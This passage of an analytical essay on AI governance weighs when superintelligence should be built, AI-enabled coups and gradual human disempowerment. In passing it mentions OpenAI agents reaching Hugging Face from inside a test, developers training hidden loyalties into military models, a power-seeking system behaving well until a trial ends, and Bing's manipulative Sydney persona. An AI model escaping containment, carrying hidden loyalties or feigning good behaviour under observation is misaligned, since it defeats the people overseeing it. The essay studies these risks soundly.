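Slowing AI could also delay the cures that people hope it will bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped make the dangers of AI widely known, takes the harm of such a delay seriously in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without it.

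He begins by comparing building it with never building it. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured disease and ageing, so that everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If P is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it gives them a longer expected life when

$$(1-P)\times 1400 > 40$$

That is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only doubled the time people had left, the highest acceptable risk would be 50%.

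Hardly anybody who supports pacing wants never to build it, so the more useful question is when. A simplified version of Bostrom's reasoning shows how the answer works. Let m be the share of people who die during a year of waiting, and Δ the amount by which that year's safety work lowers the risk. If the benefits are so large that the year itself hardly counts, waiting saves more people than it loses when

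$$(1-m)(1-P+\Delta) > 1-P$$

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so m is 0.75%. Suppose the risk is 20% today. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. If it lowered the risk to 15%, the expected number of survivors would rise from 6.4 billion to about 6.75 billion. But if the same improvement took ten years, at least 600 million people would die first, and the expected number of survivors would be about 6.3 billion, fewer than with no delay.

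By this calculation, Gould and Bostock's estimated 126-day delay would be worthwhile even if it only lowered the risk from 20% to about 19.8%. Around 20 million people would die in those four months, but superintelligence couldn't have saved them all, because it would still need time to test cures and get them to patients. Hospitals could also keep using existing models during the delay. Delayed cures therefore seem a weak objection to Amodei's waiting period, but a serious one to a pause of several decades.

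Individuals can differ widely from the average. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, so by the same formula she should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk by more than four percentage points. For a healthy 20-year-old, a reduction of 0.06 percentage points would be enough. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many old and sick people, favours moving sooner.

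The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient chooses to risk her own life, whereas a few companies would be risking everyone's, including the lives of people who would rather wait. Bostrom's calculation also deliberately counts only people alive now. This limit matters a great deal, because he argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that for someone who values all future lives equally, lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

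A more basic problem is that the model measures success in years of life. By that measure, a future in which people lived for 1,400 years but no longer had any say in how the world was run would be a complete success. Anyone who values human control for its own sake should be willing to wait longer than the formula implies, but can't use it to calculate how much longer.

Under many of the assumptions he considers, Bostrom concludes that it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because researchers can learn more about the dangers once they have the actual system to study. A badly run pause could do more harm than good. For example, if companies kept buying chips while they couldn't train new models, they might make a sudden leap in capability when the pause ended.

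Amodei's waiting period roughly follows this advice, since it begins once a company has trained a model. Pachocki's limit would make developers stop earlier, before training a model that crosses the threshold. Bostrom's order works only if companies can safely hold a finished model while they study it, but OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside a test. Until companies can reliably contain the models they are studying, stopping earlier seems safer for any model likely to be much more capable than the last.

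## Which people hold control, and how could they lose it gradually?

If companies stop before training a dangerous model, people stay in control, but those people may be a few executives and officials. On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission on science and ethics called for protecting human agency, meaning people's ability to decide and act for themselves. In *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, Humana (2026) asks whose agency the groups meant.

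Humana's example is a clerk who oversees software that ranks applicants in a housing office. Each morning she gets a list of 200 names, each with a one-line reason. She may move anyone up or down, but she has only 40 minutes for the whole list, which is 12 seconds per name. The applicants have no way to tell her what the list leaves out.

### One list, many interests

Suppose a private company supplies the software, and the city council has asked it to favour applicants who are likely to pay their rent on time.

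| Who | What they want | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | To finish the list in time | Any single placement |
| Software company | To keep its method secret and sell it to other cities | How the ranking works |
| City council | Fewer unpaid rents | The priorities, and whether to use the software |
| Applicant | Somebody to hear her circumstances | Nothing |
| Voters | Fair treatment and low taxes | The council, at the next election |

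One applicant fell behind on her rent while nursing her father and now sleeps in her car. The software puts her near the bottom of the housing list, as the council's instructions imply it should. The clerk could move her up but has no time to find out why she missed the payments. Voters could replace the council, but most of them already have homes and may like a policy that saves money. A right to a hearing would help this applicant, though it would slow the list down for everyone else.

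Parekh asks who should decide about AI as a whole: a single AI, a few companies, one government, two governments, or billions of people.

### Seizing power without soldiers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow his orders and officials to collect taxes and process arrests. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Its members got inside anyway and voted to end martial law, and he lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave some of the credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

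Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this restraint. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs those people to cooperate, or even to keep quiet. If a plot needs 500 officers, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the plot has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. If machines replace all but 20 of the officers, that chance rises to about 82%.

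A head of state could have military AI built to obey him instead of the law. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army then buys in good faith. The people running a leading AI project could keep its best systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while nobody else had anything comparable.

This is a forecast, and holding a capital city would take a great many armed machines as well as software. AI could also make coups harder. Human soldiers have often fired on crowds when ordered to, so software that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect the public better. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build in such refusals and let outsiders check the software for hidden loyalties. But anyone who can retrain the software can remove the refusals, so no single person should be able to retrain it unnoticed.

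### Who watches the people with the power to stop AI?

In August 2026, Sam Altman warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he thinks fear of losing control to machines could lead to this, because frightened people may give up a lot of liberty for safety.

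Altman runs OpenAI, one of the companies he is warning about. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he promised in April that OpenAI would resist the concentration of power and that AI companies would not make the key decisions alone, but he didn't describe a process for making those decisions. He also wrote that OpenAI might at times have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience, which is similar to the trade he criticised in August.

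A government agency that could halt a company's work, as Amodei proposes, would limit the companies' power but would also hold a great deal of power itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the auditors would come from a movement with long-standing financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It gives reasons for suspicion but no example of a biased audit. Politicians could also influence an agency's decisions. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the American government's AI testing centre sits inside the Commerce Department and has changed its name twice. An official who could stop one company's training while letting its rival continue could decide which of them leads the industry, and might ask for favours in return.

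The agency would therefore need limits of its own. The law could require it to publish its reasons for each halt and defend them in court within weeks, and each halt could expire unless the agency renewed it. A halt would still have to take effect before the appeal, because otherwise a company could keep training until the case ended.

Letting the companies regulate themselves also has a drawback. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) writes that audit reports under the White House Accord don't go to a public authority, and that governments in the Global South can only watch. A Brazilian whose job or bank depends on American AI can't vote for the president who signed the accord, and an American regulator wouldn't be accountable to her either.

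### How people could lose influence without a coup

People could lose control even if nobody tried to take it. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until no one can refuse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to whole societies.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people some of what they want. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people altogether. If machines replace that work and thought, the institutions will no longer depend on people, and voting and buying will also have less influence.

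Wages give people money to spend, and companies make what those people will buy. In the United States, pay accounts for about 60% of national income and consumer spending for about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, companies no longer need to pay many people, and strikes put little pressure on them. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to use machines.

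People could become richer while this happened. Suppose consumer spending fell from 70% of the economy to 20% while the economy grew tenfold. People could buy nearly three times as much as before, but four-fifths of production would serve some other purpose, such as building more computers. If the economy only doubled, they could buy about 43% less than before, and might have to compete with data centres for land and energy. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines take over every task. Good wages in the early years would therefore not mean that the danger had passed.

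Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas without those communities. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

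States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why governments built schools and extended the vote. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies, and used machines for policing and clerical work, would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted laws too complicated for voters or politicians to follow.

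Governments that live on oil money offer a rough test of whether depending on citizens keeps a government democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Dependence on citizens therefore seems to matter less where strong institutions already exist, though even Norway has always needed its people's work.

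These changes could reinforce one another. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and the public.

All of this could happen even if every AI system obeyed. The housing software could follow the council's instructions perfectly, and so could the systems that collect its taxes and answer its letters, but the clerk who might once have told a councillor about the woman in the car would no longer work there.

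### Would ownership, votes and advisers be enough?

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who warned about coups, doubts that everyone would lose power this way if AI were well aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he points out that people would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all the income would go to human owners, and if they did earn wages, a government could tax them. Owners would still decide what to buy, including what to watch and read.

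But ownership protects only people who own something, and many own very little. It also depends on a state that enforces property rights. People who live entirely on investments could lose everything if the government seized them, and would have no wages to help them recover. Davidson accepts that power could become extremely concentrated. He mainly disagrees that the few people at the top would lose it too, which he guesses is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

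He expects those leaders to have truthful AI advisers who would warn them in time. The leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement, and they would badly want to keep their power. But formal power can remain after real control is gone. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how the government spends them. The comparison has limits, because British monarchs noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

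Ordinary people could have AI advisers too, and a tenant with a good one might argue her case much better than she could alone. But the council and the software company would probably have more powerful ones. Even a loyal adviser can gain influence over the person it serves. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains power as its user stops questioning its answers. Showing before release that no single answer can do much harm doesn't remove this risk, because the user's trust grows afterwards.

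*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing are likely to organise against it, and fear of the technology may cause upheaval before it arrives. Kulveit's account has a serious gap here, because it mostly describes pressures that make the problem worse. But resistance works best while companies and governments still need the people who are resisting, since a general strike would have little effect if nobody needed the strikers' work.

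Davidson suggests that people can respond to these problems as they appear. A gradual change gives them longer to notice, but it may also weaken the unions, courts and elections they would use to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki call the loss permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence, so those means deserve the most protection. It seems more likely that most people would lose influence to a small group than that everybody would lose it to machines, but those who lost it would have no more say in one case than in the other.

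### Keeping power spread out

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it first, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Some partial remedies already have a track record.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less social bias and did equally well at language and mathematics. The experiment showed that the public can write usable rules, but Anthropic framed the exercise and didn't have to adopt the result.

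Deliberation has had more force when politicians agreed to act on it. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly chosen members, recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters agreed by about two to one in a referendum the next year. The new law came over two years after the assembly's first meeting, which would be far too long to decide whether to release each new model. Citizens could instead set rules in advance, such as a limit on acceptable risk, and leave an agency to apply them.

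Dividing authority worked in South Korea because parliament could overrule the president and had people willing to do it. For AI, a company's board, an outside regulator and a court could each have the power to stop a dangerous system. McKee asks for a named person who can stop the system, and for a way of stopping it that someone has already used or tested. Requiring several bodies to agree before a company may restart a system would protect the public more than requiring all of them to agree before the company must stop it.

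The right to contest a decision helps people whom majorities overlook, but it can work slowly. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that the debt it had claimed from one woman, Deanna Amato, under its Robodebt scheme was unlawful. The scheme collapsed soon afterwards, but it had already been running for about four years. Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026) reports a call for a stronger right to human review, together with a public trust to reduce dependence on foreign technology companies.

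Wide access to AI could stop one group from having abilities that nobody else can match. But if people can use a model only through the company that runs it, the company can raise the price, change the model or cut them off. If the developer releases an open-weight model, publishing the numbers it learned in training, people can keep copies and run them on their own computers. Criminals can do the same, and the developer can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Neither kind of access gives people a vote on what the company builds next.

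Finally, people have to remain able to do the work they hand over to software. In 2006, Dutch campaigners showed they could tamper with the country's voting computers, and within three years the Netherlands had gone back to paper ballots. The return was fairly easy because many people still knew how to run a paper election. Taking back a tax system that software had run for thirty years would be much harder, so a government would need to keep some trained staff and readable rules even when they looked like a waste of money.

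### Should people always have the last word?

Some people think that a well-aligned AI should eventually take over many of the big decisions. Opponents call this view "handoverism". Davidson thinks refusing to hand over could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Human governments have started wars and caused famines, and people at the bottom of a council's housing list might well prefer to have a fair AI decide who gets a home.

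Leading figures in the industry publicly reject handing society over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that the companies have no better plan. He thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He also quotes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic want to give AI some decision-making power. He suspects that this claim largely reflects OpenAI's view of its rival.

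AI systems might one day have moral claims of their own. If a system could suffer, treating it purely as property could be a serious wrong, and its owners would have a motive to deny that it suffered. But *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), which compares futures in which people are right or wrong about whether AI is conscious, rates the risk of human disempowerment as high when people believe it is, even if they are right, and as medium when they don't. One reason is that systems with legal rights could exploit people's trust. Laws could still forbid cruelty to AI systems while people kept political authority, just as children have strong moral claims but can't vote.

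Human authority doesn't have to be absolute. Constitutions stop majorities from doing certain things, and many parliaments let independent central banks set interest rates. Parliaments can still change the law if a bank does badly, but a superintelligent system that ran the economy, the police and the communications network might be impossible to remove, even by changing the law.

Keeping authority twenty years too long would delay better decisions and could lead to many deaths, but handing it over twenty years too early is the worse mistake because people may never get it back. A trial period wouldn't fully remove this risk, because a power-seeking system could behave well until the trial ended, and people would grow more dependent on it in the meantime.

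A cautious approach is to hand over limited tasks for a fixed time, while people can still take them back. For example, a council could let software rank applicants for two years, then have staff rank them by hand for a month before deciding whether to renew the contract. If the staff couldn't manage it, the council would find out while it could still train more people.
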